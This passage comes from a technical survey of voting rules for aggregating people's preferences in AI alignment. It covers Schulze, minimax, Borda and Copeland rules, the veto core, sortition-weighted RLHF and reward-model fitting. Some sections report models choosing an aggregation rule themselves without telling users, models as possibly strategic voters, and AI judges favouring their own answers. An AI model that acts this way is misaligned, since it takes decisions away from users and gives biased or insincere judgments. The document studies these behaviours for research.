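3. The participants rank the four themselves, and the Schulze rule selects a winner.
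4. The participants criticize the winner in writing, the system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants vote again.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a clone-independent rule so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and also wrote a statement, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. In three further sets of groups, between 64 and 68 per cent of participants preferred the revised statement to the one that had first won.

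Looking back at the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. This supports predicting people's rankings and holding a vote on them, but it doesn't show that the Schulze rule works better than minimax or Borda would, because the experiments that removed parts of the system tested the predictions and the fine-tuning, not the voting rule.

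*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the first vote in each round also relies on predicted preferences. If the model predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others', those people have less influence even though everyone has equal weight. The participants' later vote can correct this only if one of the four surviving statements suits the people who lost influence.

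The researchers checked how the system treats minorities by estimating how much each opinion contributed to the wording of the winning statement. Majority and minority opinions at first counted roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques, minority opinions counted for more than their share. The drafting model probably caused much of this shift, since a rule that only picks a winner cannot add a dissenter's point to the text.

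*Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system in which each user has an AI representative that ranks candidate statements and can write new ones if an important position seems to be missing. The Schulze rule again selects the winner. No single central model controls the list of candidates in this system, but people no longer have to read or rank the statements themselves.

### Are majority rules right for finding common ground?

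Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the Schulze rule is the wrong choice for such a system because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They regard the influence of minorities in the experiments as an average result that is not guaranteed for each group. Their criticism also applies to every other Condorcet-consistent rule.

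One proposal is to choose from the *proportional veto core*, which Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with a share t of the stakeholders can block an output x if its members all prefer the same set of outputs to x, and this set makes up more than 1 − t of the list. The core contains the outputs that no group can block. When stakeholders split 51–49 over five outputs, a to e, each group can block any output that its members rank below at least three others. The smaller group can therefore block a and b, its two lowest-ranked outputs, and the larger group can block d and e, which are its two lowest, so only c is left in the core.

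The core of a finite list always contains at least one output. Stakeholders can find one by taking turns removing their least favourite output. Chooi and colleagues adapt this to language models, which can produce an almost unlimited number of statements. Their method draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes the statement that person likes least, until one remains. The sample size needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the population.

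In the 101-stakeholder profile, only A is in the core. The 49 people who rank D first can block Copeland's choice, B, because they prefer D, E and A to it. The 50 who rank A first can block D and E. If the three groups have equal weight, only B is in the core, and the two people who rank A last can block A by themselves.

That second result depends on near-duplicates. If we remove C and E and keep the equal weights, no group can block A, B or D. A group's size determines how much of the list it must prefer to an output in order to block it, so whoever generates the list affects what each group can block. Chooi and colleagues see this as an advantage if the list comes from a source that everyone accepts. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-independent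 Condorcet rule chooses the insult. Under the veto core, any group with more than 1 per cent of the people can block it.

They compared several rules on six political topics, using 100 simulated people and 100 statements per topic. Each rule was applied to a random 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They measured roughly what share of people would have to be left out of every group so that no group could block the winner. On abortion, this share averaged 0.08 per cent for a rule designed to choose from the core, 0.75 for Borda, 1.1 for Schulze and 8.7 for the count of first choices. On the other five topics, Schulze averaged 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Schulze therefore came close to the core in these tests, even though its worst case is bad. One language model simulated all the people, which may make them less divided than real groups.

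Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, take the egalitarian approach. Their method builds a statement a few words at a time and tries to maximize the fit for the worst-off person, the one whose opinion it matches least. To measure fit, they prompt a language model with each person's opinion and calculate how surprising the statement is to that model. The average surprise score for the worst-off person was 2.9 with their best search method, 9.7 with a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same model, and 15.7 with the original Habermas Machine. Generating up to 50 candidate statements did not clearly improve the Habermas Machine's results.

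This comparison favours the new method, because the method searches for statements that score well on the measure used to judge it. The original machine also used a different language model, which could make its wording more surprising regardless of its content. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the measure correlates fairly weakly with people's ratings.

A more general difficulty with egalitarian rules is that participants can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe this problem in connection with a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which could maximize anything from the group's total welfare to the welfare of its most dissatisfied member. Both objectives are open to exaggeration because they require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. An egalitarian rule is especially vulnerable because a single person who claims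 to find an output unbearable can outweigh everyone else.

Majoritarians reply that every vote should count equally. If the developer chooses c in the 51–49 case, 51 per cent of people would rather have a, and the developer has let 49 votes count for more than 51 in that comparison. Protecting one group's interests in this way always gives less weight to someone else's vote.

Condorcet-consistent rules also choose compromises when enough people are in the middle. Suppose 45 per cent of stakeholders rank three outputs a, c, b, another 45 per cent rank them b, c, a, and 10 per cent rank c first. Output c beats each of the others by 55–45, even though it has the fewest first places. A stakeholder who is in the minority on one prompt may also be in the majority on the next. This does not help a religious or ethnic group that loses on every prompt that matters to it. A guaranteed veto is worth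 more to such a group than an occasional win.

Chooi and colleagues suggest that a developer could combine the two approaches by restricting any voting rule to outputs in the core. Minimax would then choose c in the 51–49 case and A for the 101 stakeholders. A rule restricted this way would no longer be Condorcet-consistent, since a minority may block the Condorcet winner.

### Representative panels and simulated stakeholders

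Developers can also apply weights when they train a model on people's preferences. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed the method for selecting citizens' assemblies by lot. They used comparisons from 1,394 raters and set quotas for seven attributes, including age, education and religion, to match US adults. An algorithm then found a lottery over panels of 145 raters that meet the quotas, making the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible.

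They tested two ways of using this lottery. The *Hard Panel* method draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The *Soft Panel* method keeps everyone but weights each rater i by πᵢ, the probability that the lottery selects them. It minimizes

(1/k) Σ πᵢ Lᵢ,

where k = 145 is the panel size and Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons. Taking an average for each rater stops people who submitted many comparisons from counting for more. The formula equals the Hard Panel's loss averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw.

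A language model judged the trained models by ranking their answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles, which about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the Hard Panel version beat one trained on all the raters without weights 61.8 per cent of the time, while the Soft Panel version beat it only 52 per cent of the time. The order of the trained models was the same under Copeland, Borda and several other ways of combining the judge's rankings.

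These results suggest that the composition of the panel matters, but they don't isolate its effect. The unweighted baseline also lacked the adjustment for how many comparisons each rater submitted, so some of the gain may come from that adjustment. The large gap between the Hard and Soft Panels is odd, because the Soft Panel represents the average of all possible Hard Panels. The researchers drew only one Hard Panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the study's US sample, although the quotas matched US demographics.

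*Lark*, a system that generates plans for decisions with several stakeholders, uses influence weights instead. Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, have a language model simulate the stakeholders, who rank k candidate plans. Each plan x then receives the score

B(x) = Σ w(j) × (k − place of x in j's ranking),

where w(j) is stakeholder j's influence and the weights add up to 1. This is the Borda rule with weights. In 30 invented scenarios, two AI judges gave the full system an average of 29.4 points out of 50. Replacing the ranked vote with simple averaging lowered the score by 2.4 points.

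The judges scored qualities such as completeness and clarity, so the test provides little evidence about whether the weights were fair. The formula also doesn't specify how to set them. Tanugula and colleagues describe the scoring as robust to strategic voting, but the Borda rule is well known to be vulnerable to it. In an earlier example, one voter changed the winner from z to x just by moving z down their ranking.

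### Who chooses the rule

In all these systems, the designers chose the rule and the weights. When several people ask a chatbot to choose for them, the model may pick the rule and weights itself without telling them. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) calls the right to make this decision *aggregation-rule authority* and tests how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus handle it.

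Each test gave a model two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating. In one case, the first user gave options C and D ratings of 1 and 4, and the second user gave them 9 and 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, while D has the higher minimum, 4 against 1. Du used 2,000 sets of ratings, half of them random and half from a film website, and collected 18,000 responses under three conditions:

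| Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The users | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures show how often the model recommended a single option when the two criteria disagreed. When nobody had said who should choose, the models nearly always recommended one. When the users had kept the choice for themselves, the models almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the users to decide. They still recommended an option when both users rated it highest, though Qwen did so in only 83 per cent of such cases.

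When users left the choice to the model, the result depended on which model they asked. With the random ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total 79 per cent of the time, Claude 53 per cent and Qwen 81 per cent. With the film ratings, the figures were 58, 40.5 and 86 per cent. The models could all apply either criterion without error when told to, so arithmetic mistakes don't explain the differences. The models also didn't follow fixed policies, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude.

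Du tested only pairs of users, and majority comparisons help little with groups that small. One user preferred C to D and the other preferred D to C, so the two options tie under both Copeland's rule and minimax if they are the only options. Majority comparisons would be more informative in larger groups, but a model that picks its own rule could still switch rules between requests. A developer can prevent this by naming the rule in the model's instructions or having the model ask users which rule they want.

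## How often the rules disagree, and what it costs to find out

The choice among Condorcet-consistent rules matters only when there is no Condorcet winner. How often that happens depends on the number of outputs, the number of stakeholders and how their opinions divide.

### If people ranked at random

Social choice theorists often begin with a model called *impartial culture*, in which people rank independently and every ranking is equally likely. Three stakeholders can rank three outputs in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these form a cycle. The probability that there is no Condorcet winner is therefore 5.6 per cent, and it rises with the number of outputs and stakeholders:

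| Outputs | Three stakeholders | Very many stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 48.9% |

In a very large panel, one output's margins over the others behave like normal variables with a correlation of 1/3. The probability that some output among m beats all the rest is then

m ∫ φ(z) Φ(z/√2)^(m−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With 20 outputs this is only 32 per cent. For five people ranking four statements, as in a vote of the Habermas Machine, the probability of no Condorcet winner is 13.9 per cent.

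The *Luce model* allows some outputs to be more popular than others. Each output has a positive weight, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining outputs with probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues prove that Condorcet winners become rare under this model too as the number of outputs, m, grows. For a fixed panel of n ≥ 3 people and weights within fixed limits, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as m^(1 − n/⌈n/2⌉), where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. This rate is 1/√m for three people and 1/m^(2/3) for five. The probability of a cycle somewhere on the list approaches 1 much faster, but a cycle among poor outputs doesn't matter if another output beats them all.

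These results describe small panels and long lists. The Luce model gives the opposite result if the list stays fixed and the panel grows. Suppose one of ten outputs has twice the weight of each of the others. Each person then prefers it to any given rival with probability 2/3. In a panel of 1,000, about 667 people will prefer it to any given rival, so it is almost certain to be the Condorcet winner. A developer with a handful of raters and hundreds of sampled outputs will probably need a rule for cycles, while one with a thousand raters and four outputs may seldom need it.

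### Why real rankings differ from random ones

Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, distinguishes candidates' general quality, on which voters largely agree, from their positions on issues, on which voters conflict. Conflict over several issues can produce cycles, but differences in quality suppress them because most voters put the same candidates near the top. Random rankings contain no agreement on quality, so they overstate how often cycles occur when some outputs are plainly better than others.

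Cycles can be uncommon even when people disagree only on issues. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that none can occur if voters' ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, because the candidate nearer the centre then wins each comparison. Cycles can still arise from the sampling accidents and voter errors mentioned earlier, and Darlington adds a third cause, an asymmetric population. In a simulation of ten million elections, each with 75 voters and ten candidates, both drawn from a symmetric distribution over two issues, 2.6 per cent had no Condorcet winner, compared with nearly half for random rankings of ten candidates. Darlington considers that rate close to the frequency in real elections, where two large surveys found cycles only occasionally.

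Random rankings can also understate how often cycles occur. If the public consists of three equal camps whose rankings are shifted versions of one another, a large representative panel is certain to produce a cycle, whereas random rankings of three outputs would produce one less than 9 per cent of the time. Filtering may also make cycles more common. Darlington suggests that candidates on a ballot differ little in quality because screening has already removed the weak ones. A developer who discards poor outputs before asking for rankings likewise removes the differences on which people would have agreed.

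### Cycles in data on models

Measured rates of majority cycles in people's rankings of model outputs are hard to find. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of possible mixes of rankings of three outputs produce a cycle, but they treat all mixes as equally likely rather than using rankings collected from people.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The voters were performance measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the candidates were language models. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measures produced a cycle among any three models. Even with only ten models, there would be 2,400 combinations to check (20 trios of measures times 120 trios of models). If the measures ranked models at random, one combination in 18 would be a cycle, so a search would almost always find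 one. The figure shows that performance measures conflict, but not how often there was no overall winner, let alone how often people's preferences cycle.

A single language model can also produce a cycle if it makes the same comparisons repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles by supposing that the model draws on several consistent orderings, one at a time. If so, sampling many judgments from one AI judge would pose much the same problem as surveying a divided panel.

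### Several rules on the same data

Darlington compared rules on simulated elections in which a cycle had occurred. After each rule had chosen, the simulation moved every voter a small random distance, up to five times, until a Condorcet winner emerged. A rule scored a hit if it had already chosen that candidate. About two thirds of the elections produced no Condorcet winner in five moves, and Darlington dropped them. The remaining 100,000 gave these results:

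| Rule | Hits | Misses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 73,017 | 26,981 | 2 |
| Schulze | 67,965 | 21,878 | 10,157 |
| Borda, used only to resolve cycles | 47,901 | 52,099 | – |
| Copeland | 2,057 | 324 | 97,619 |

Copeland's low score reflects ties more than bad choices. The most likely cause of the ties is a cycle of three leading candidates, which Copeland's rule always ties if each of them beats every candidate outside the cycle. When it chose a single winner, it was right 86 per cent of the time, though those may have been easier cases. Minimax had a tie-breaker, and ties counted as failures for rules without one. The test also suits minimax, because minimax chooses the candidate who needs the fewest extra supporters to become the Condorcet winner.

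Darlington had earlier run eleven simulation studies with six definitions of the best candidate, and minimax with an added tie-breaker performed best in all of them. Minimax's lead over Schulze's rule shrinks when ties are excluded. In a million elections with 75 voters, there were 873 in which Schulze's rule produced no tie, minimax chose a different candidate, and one rule did better than the other. With 500 voters there were 25. Across three panel sizes, minimax did better in 54 per cent of such cases, compared with 77 per cent in the earlier test, where ties counted against Schulze's rule.

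Choosing between a Condorcet-consistent rule and another kind of rule mattered far more. In another of Darlington's simulations, with 100 voters and ten candidates, minimax and the count of first choices picked different winners in about 70 per cent of elections. When they did, the minimax winner was closer to the centre of opinion 97 per cent of the time. All these simulations assume a single population with a centre, so they provide little evidence about a public divided into separate camps.

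A test with real language models points to small differences as well. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions and then rank all six anonymous answers, including their own. Several rules combined the rankings for each question. The researchers compared the results with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between pairs of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship:

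| Rule | General questions, Pearson | General questions, Kendall | School maths, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.695 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.665 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.659 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 | 0.670 |

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, came closest to the human order on both Pearson measures. Dodgson's rule led on Kendall's measure for general questions, where Copeland's rule fell behind Borda's. These gaps are small compared with the variation between questions. On the general set, Pearson correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The human order was the same for every question in a set, so a rule could score lower for correctly ranking a usually weaker model first when it gave the best answer. The published maths results contain at least one error, since the highest Kendall correlation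 they give for Copeland's rule is below the median. Gao and colleagues did not test minimax.

Researchers applied voting rules to benchmarks before chatbots became common. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treated the tasks in two language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, as voters and the systems as candidates. On GLUE, one system beat all 29 others and also had the highest average score. On SuperGLUE, minimax and Borda agreed with the average score on the best system, but Copeland's rule did not. Copeland and minimax would have agreed if SuperGLUE had a Condorcet winner. It had none, so the choice between the two rules affected which system came first.

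When used to rank all 30 of GLUE's systems, minimax left 21 tied with at least one other, compared with six under Copeland's rule. With only about ten tasks as voters, a system's largest opposition can take only a few values, so many systems share the same one. These ties matter less to a developer who needs only a winner, but they are a reason not to use minimax to rank a long list when the panel is small.

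### Asking for the next-best output

So far, everyone has ranked every output. That is reasonable for four outputs, but ranking 20 takes much more effort, and deliberation platforms may collect thousands of statements. A developer could instead ask people for their favourite, then their next favourite, and stop once the winner is certain.

Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study how many such questions a developer might waste. They divide the number of questions asked by the fewest that would have proved the winner if the developer had known everyone's ranking in advance, and call the largest possible value of this ratio the *competitive ratio*. Even with the best strategy for choosing questions, the competitive ratio is on the order of m for every Condorcet-consistent rule.

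Their proof uses outputs w and c, and two groups of other outputs, X and Y, each containing m/2 − 1 outputs:

| Stakeholders | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| n/2 − 1 | w, c, then X, then Y |
| 2 | Y, then c, w, then X |
| 2 | X, then c, w, then Y |
| n/2 − 5 | X, then Y, then c, w |
| 2 | X, then Y, then w, c |

Output w is the Condorcet winner, but it beats each rival by only n/2 + 1 votes to n/2 − 1. If the two people in the last row ranked c above w, c would be the Condorcet winner instead. These two and the people in the row above all name the same m − 2 outputs before reaching w or c, so the developer can't tell the two groups apart until then. In the worst case, the developer has to question nearly everyone in the last two rows almost to the end of their rankings.

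With 1,000 stakeholders and 20 outputs, this takes at least 496 × 19 = 9,424 questions. Someone who already knew the rankings could prove the result with 613. They would ask each of the 499 people in the first row one question to show that they rank w first, then ask six others 19 questions each to get the remaining votes. As the panel grows, the ratio between these two question counts approaches at least m − 1 in this example.

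Rules that award points by position vary widely:

| Rule | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | 2 |
| One point for each of a person's top k outputs, k ≥ 2 | k |
| Fewest last places | m − 1 |
| Borda | between 3 and the order of √m |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule | on the order of m |

Counting first choices has a low ratio because asking all n stakeholders for their favourite takes n questions, and fewer than n/2 can never prove who won. Not all positional rules have low ratios, since choosing the output with the fewest last places has a ratio as high as that of a Condorcet-consistent rule. GPT-5.6 Sol derived an upper limit of 20√m on the ratio for Borda. Collecting full rankings already guarantees a ratio of at most m, so the new limit helps only when there are more than 400 outputs.

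Real rankings are much easier than the worst case. Shah and Yu tested a simple procedure on more than 7,000 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection. The procedure asks everyone for their first choice, then their second, and so on, and stops asking each person once they have named every option that could still win. The median ratio was typically close to 2, including for Copeland's rule and minimax, and did not clearly rise with the number of options.

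The number of questions needed also depends on their type. In the example above, the developer could ask each person in the last two rows whether they prefer w to c, which would take one question instead of up to 19. The difficulty would be working out which pair to ask about. Shah and Yu leave pairwise questions to future work.

### Stopping after the top few

A simpler approach is to ask everyone for only their top k outputs and choose a winner from those partial rankings. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang, 2020) treats the outputs a person leaves out as tied at the bottom, as Holliday does, and then applies the usual rules. Under minimax, the winner is the output whose smallest support against any rival is largest. If k is 1, Copeland's rule and minimax both reduce to counting first choices.

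Minimax can choose badly when stakeholders list only some of the outputs. It scores each output by the smallest number of stakeholders who prefer it to any one rival. Ayadi and colleagues show that when each stakeholder lists k of m outputs, the true winner's score on the full rankings can be between m − k and m − k + 1 times that of the output chosen from the short lists. Their construction, applied to 20 stakeholders who each list five of 20 outputs, gives every output the same score on the short lists. A fixed tie-breaking order can then select an output to which 19 of the 20 people prefer one particular alternative, even though the full rankings contain a Condorcet winner that at least 15 people prefer to any given rival.

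Copeland's rule has no limit of this kind. When applied to short lists, it can choose an output that loses to every other output in the full rankings, even when another output beats them all. Ayadi and colleagues note that a Copeland score is a poor measure of welfare, so an unlimited ratio of scores doesn't mean an unlimited loss to people. Choosing such an output is still a serious failure, because the rule is meant to find the output with the most wins.

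For more typical cases, they used the *Mallows model*, in which each person's ranking is a noisy copy of one shared ranking. A number φ sets the noise, from 0, where everyone agrees, to 1, where rankings are random. With seven options and only the top two listed, the rules found their own true winner this often:

| Noise φ | Copeland, 100 voters | Minimax, 100 voters | Copeland, 500 voters | Minimax, 500 voters |
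|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94.7% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 82.2% | 87.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| 0.9 | 62.0% | 73.5% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Adding voters raises the success rate as long as there is a shared ranking to find, and missing information usually lowers it more for Copeland's rule. If φ is below 1, the top option in the shared ranking will almost certainly be the Condorcet winner in a large panel, so the rules would agree anyway. The high success rates come from such cases, so the table is little evidence of how well the rules work when the public is divided.

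Ayadi and colleagues also drew samples from the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. With 50 voters and only each voter's top three choices, most rules, including Copeland's and minimax, selected their true winner about 75 per cent of the time. Larger samples needed fewer choices per voter. A developer with a small panel should therefore ask each rater for a longer list than a developer with thousands of raters would need.

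Top-k lists leave the lower part of every ranking blank, so they often miss comparisons between less popular outputs. Gao and colleagues collected such comparisons by giving each AI judge a different set of three answers out of six, chosen so that the comparisons linked all six. Under Kemeny's rule, agreement with the human order stayed close to the level reached with full rankings. They did not report how Copeland's rule would perform with this method.

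### Language models as voters

When AI judges or representatives do the ranking, the developer also has to ask whether their rankings are sincere. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every deterministic rule under which at least three options can win is open to strategic voting, unless one voter always decides the outcome. This means that for some combination of rankings, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

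Under Copeland's rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, even with only three voters. Suppose their true rankings are B, A, C; A, B, C; and C, A, B, and that ties go to B. Output A beats both others by 2–1 and wins. If the first voter submits B, C, A instead, A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A. Copeland's rule ties all three, and the tie-breaker selects B, the first voter's favourite.

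*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models exploit such opportunities. It covers Copeland's rule, Borda, instant runoff, approval voting and plurality voting, but not minimax. Each test gives a model its true preferences, the other voters' ballots and the voting rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit and checks whether the model's own ballot improved the result. Different prompts ask the model to vote sincerely, strategically, in a civic-minded way or as an expert would.

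The planned study would collect 9,600 responses from four models across 600 elections, but the paper reports only baselines for scoring them, so it offers no evidence yet on how often language models vote strategically. The closest result it cites comes from a study that trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. Manipulation was comparatively easy under Borda and hard under instant runoff.

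There is better evidence that models favour their own answers. On Gao and colleagues' general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked its own answers 3.0 out of six on average, while the other models ranked them 3.9. The answers were anonymous, so the difference need not reflect a deliberate strategy. Combining all the rankings with Kemeny's rule almost removed Haiku's advantage. Its average place hardly changed when the researchers left out models' rankings of their own answers. The rule worked less well for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose average place moved from 2.4 to 2.7 when those rankings were left out. With only six judges, not letting models rank their own output is a more reliable way to avoid the problem.

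## What reward-model training does to stakeholders' rankings

Developers usually collect comparisons on many prompts, fit one reward model to all the comparisons, and train the language model towards outputs that score highly, instead of holding a vote on each prompt. When stakeholders disagree, the fitting method determines which output scores highest, so it works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

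### With free scores, the fit follows the Borda rule

A Bradley-Terry reward model predicts that a share σ(r(x) − r(y)) of people prefer x to y, where r(x) is the score of x and, as before, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If p(x, y) is the share who actually prefer x to y, training looks for the scores that minimize

−Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs. The loss is high when the scores make common preferences look unlikely.

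As noted earlier, the fit orders outputs as the Borda rule does if each output has its own free score. The data must also cover every pair equally. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and the proof is short:

1. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) is zero. This gives Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y), summing over every y other than x. In other words, the number of wins the scores predict for x equals its actual number.
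2. The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of stakeholders.
3. Add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides. The left-hand side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y)) and the sum now includes x itself.
4. The function f is the same for every output and increases with t. So x has a higher reward than y exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fit is therefore not Condorcet-consistent. In the 21-stakeholder example about basic income, it gives the highest reward to B, although C is the Condorcet winner. Halpern and colleagues say the fit generally favours widely acceptable outputs over polarizing ones. Critics of the Borda rule object that this lets bland answers beat distinctive ones.

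For the 101 stakeholders, the Borda scores are 298 for A, 250 for D, 207 for B, 149 for E and 106 for C, so A gets the highest reward. The scores fit the cycle badly. They predict that 70 per cent prefer A to B, but 98 per cent do, and that 61 per cent prefer A to D, but a narrow majority prefers D.

### Majority labels turn it into Copeland's rule

Suppose the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's preference, so that p(x, y) becomes 1 if most people prefer x and 0 if most prefer y. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that the same fit then ranks outputs by Copeland score. The proof above still holds, except that the right-hand side in step 1 now counts the comparisons x wins.

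| Output | Borda score | Fitted reward | Majority wins | Fitted reward with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 298 | 0.87 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 207 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.91 |
| C | 106 | −0.87 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 250 | 0.42 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 149 | −0.47 | 1 | −0.91 |

This single preprocessing step replaces A with B in first place, although 99 of the 101 stakeholders prefer A to B. The new rewards predict that 71 per cent of people would choose B over A. They also rate C equal to A, although the same 99 stakeholders prefer A to C.

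The result holds if every pair has a majority verdict, every pair counts equally in the loss, each output's score can vary independently, and there are finite scores that minimize the loss. Such scores don't exist if the outputs split into two groups and one group wins every comparison with the other, because the loss then keeps falling as the groups' scores move apart. With majority labels, this happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A small penalty on the squared scores solves this without changing the order, since it adds another term that increases with r(x) to the left-hand side in step 3.

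The proof works for any labels that add up to 1 for each pair, so a developer can also choose labels between the two extremes. For example, a developer could record a tie unless the majority exceeds 55 per cent. For the 101 stakeholders, this turns all the 52–49 and 51–50 results into ties, and A comes first with 3 points, ahead of D with 2.5 and B with 2. But an output that wins all its comparisons narrowly may no longer come first. Relabelling also cannot reproduce minimax. In the 15-stakeholder profile, minimax chooses d, which loses all three of its comparisons, and any labels that favour the majority's side put d last.

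### How developers label comparisons in practice

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels, on the view that minority answers are noise, but they don't estimate the share that do. Xiao and colleagues describe a different practice, in which only one person labels each comparison because a second label would double the cost. Each label is then 0 or 1 without a majority vote, so fitting the reward model again amounts to counting wins. They prove that the reward model will find the Condorcet winner if the labels contain one, and offer this as an explanation of why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well.

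The explanation is weaker than it looks, because the Condorcet winner in a few recorded labels may not be the Condorcet winner among stakeholders. Suppose a different randomly chosen stakeholder labels each pair in the 21-stakeholder example. The probability that C, the true Condorcet winner, wins all three of its comparisons is 13/21 × 11/21 × 14/21, or 22 per cent. For B, it is 13/21 × 10/21 × 1, or 29 per cent. B is therefore more likely than C to be the Condorcet winner in the recorded labels.

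With single labels, an output's expected number of wins is its Borda score divided by the number of stakeholders. If a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once, the individual labels average out to the shares p(x, y), and the fit moves back towards the Borda rule. Often one person ranks a whole set of outputs. Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 OpenAI paper in which each rater ranked between four and nine outputs. The comparisons for such a prompt, taken alone, only reproduce that rater's ranking.

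Collecting several labels per pair would give better information about stakeholders, but the developer would then have to decide how to combine the labels. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the majority label for each pair. This is a good choice when there is a Condorcet winner, but, like Copeland's rule, it ignores the size of each majority.

### When outputs share parameters

A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can't set each output's score independently, but it can score outputs that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple model of this situation called *linear social choice*. Each output has numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. One way to build such a reward model is to take the features from a pretrained language model and fit only the weights.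 Ge and colleagues assume that each stakeholder also ranks outputs by a weighted sum of these features, with their own weights.

*Unanimity* requires that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of outputs form a consistent ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the reward model reproduces it. When each output's score can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies unanimity but can violate pairwise majority consistency. When the scores depend on shared weights, it can violate both, as can any method that minimizes a similar convex loss.

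A small example modelled on theirs shows how. Each output has two features, measured relative to output c:

| Output | Detail | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two thirds of the stakeholders give detail a weight of 1 and sources a weight of 3, so they rank the outputs a, b, c′, c. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and sources a weight of 0, so they rank the outputs c′, c, b, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives weights of about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for sources. With these weights, c′ loses more reward for its lack of detail than it gains for its sources, so c gets the higher reward.

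The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those comparisons largely determine the weights. Outputs a and b, for example, differ only in how detailed they are, so the reward model can match the majority's preference for a over b only by giving detail a positive weight. Outputs c and c′ are so similar that any moderate weights give them almost equal rewards. Ranking them correctly would reduce the loss very little and make the other comparisons fit slightly worse.

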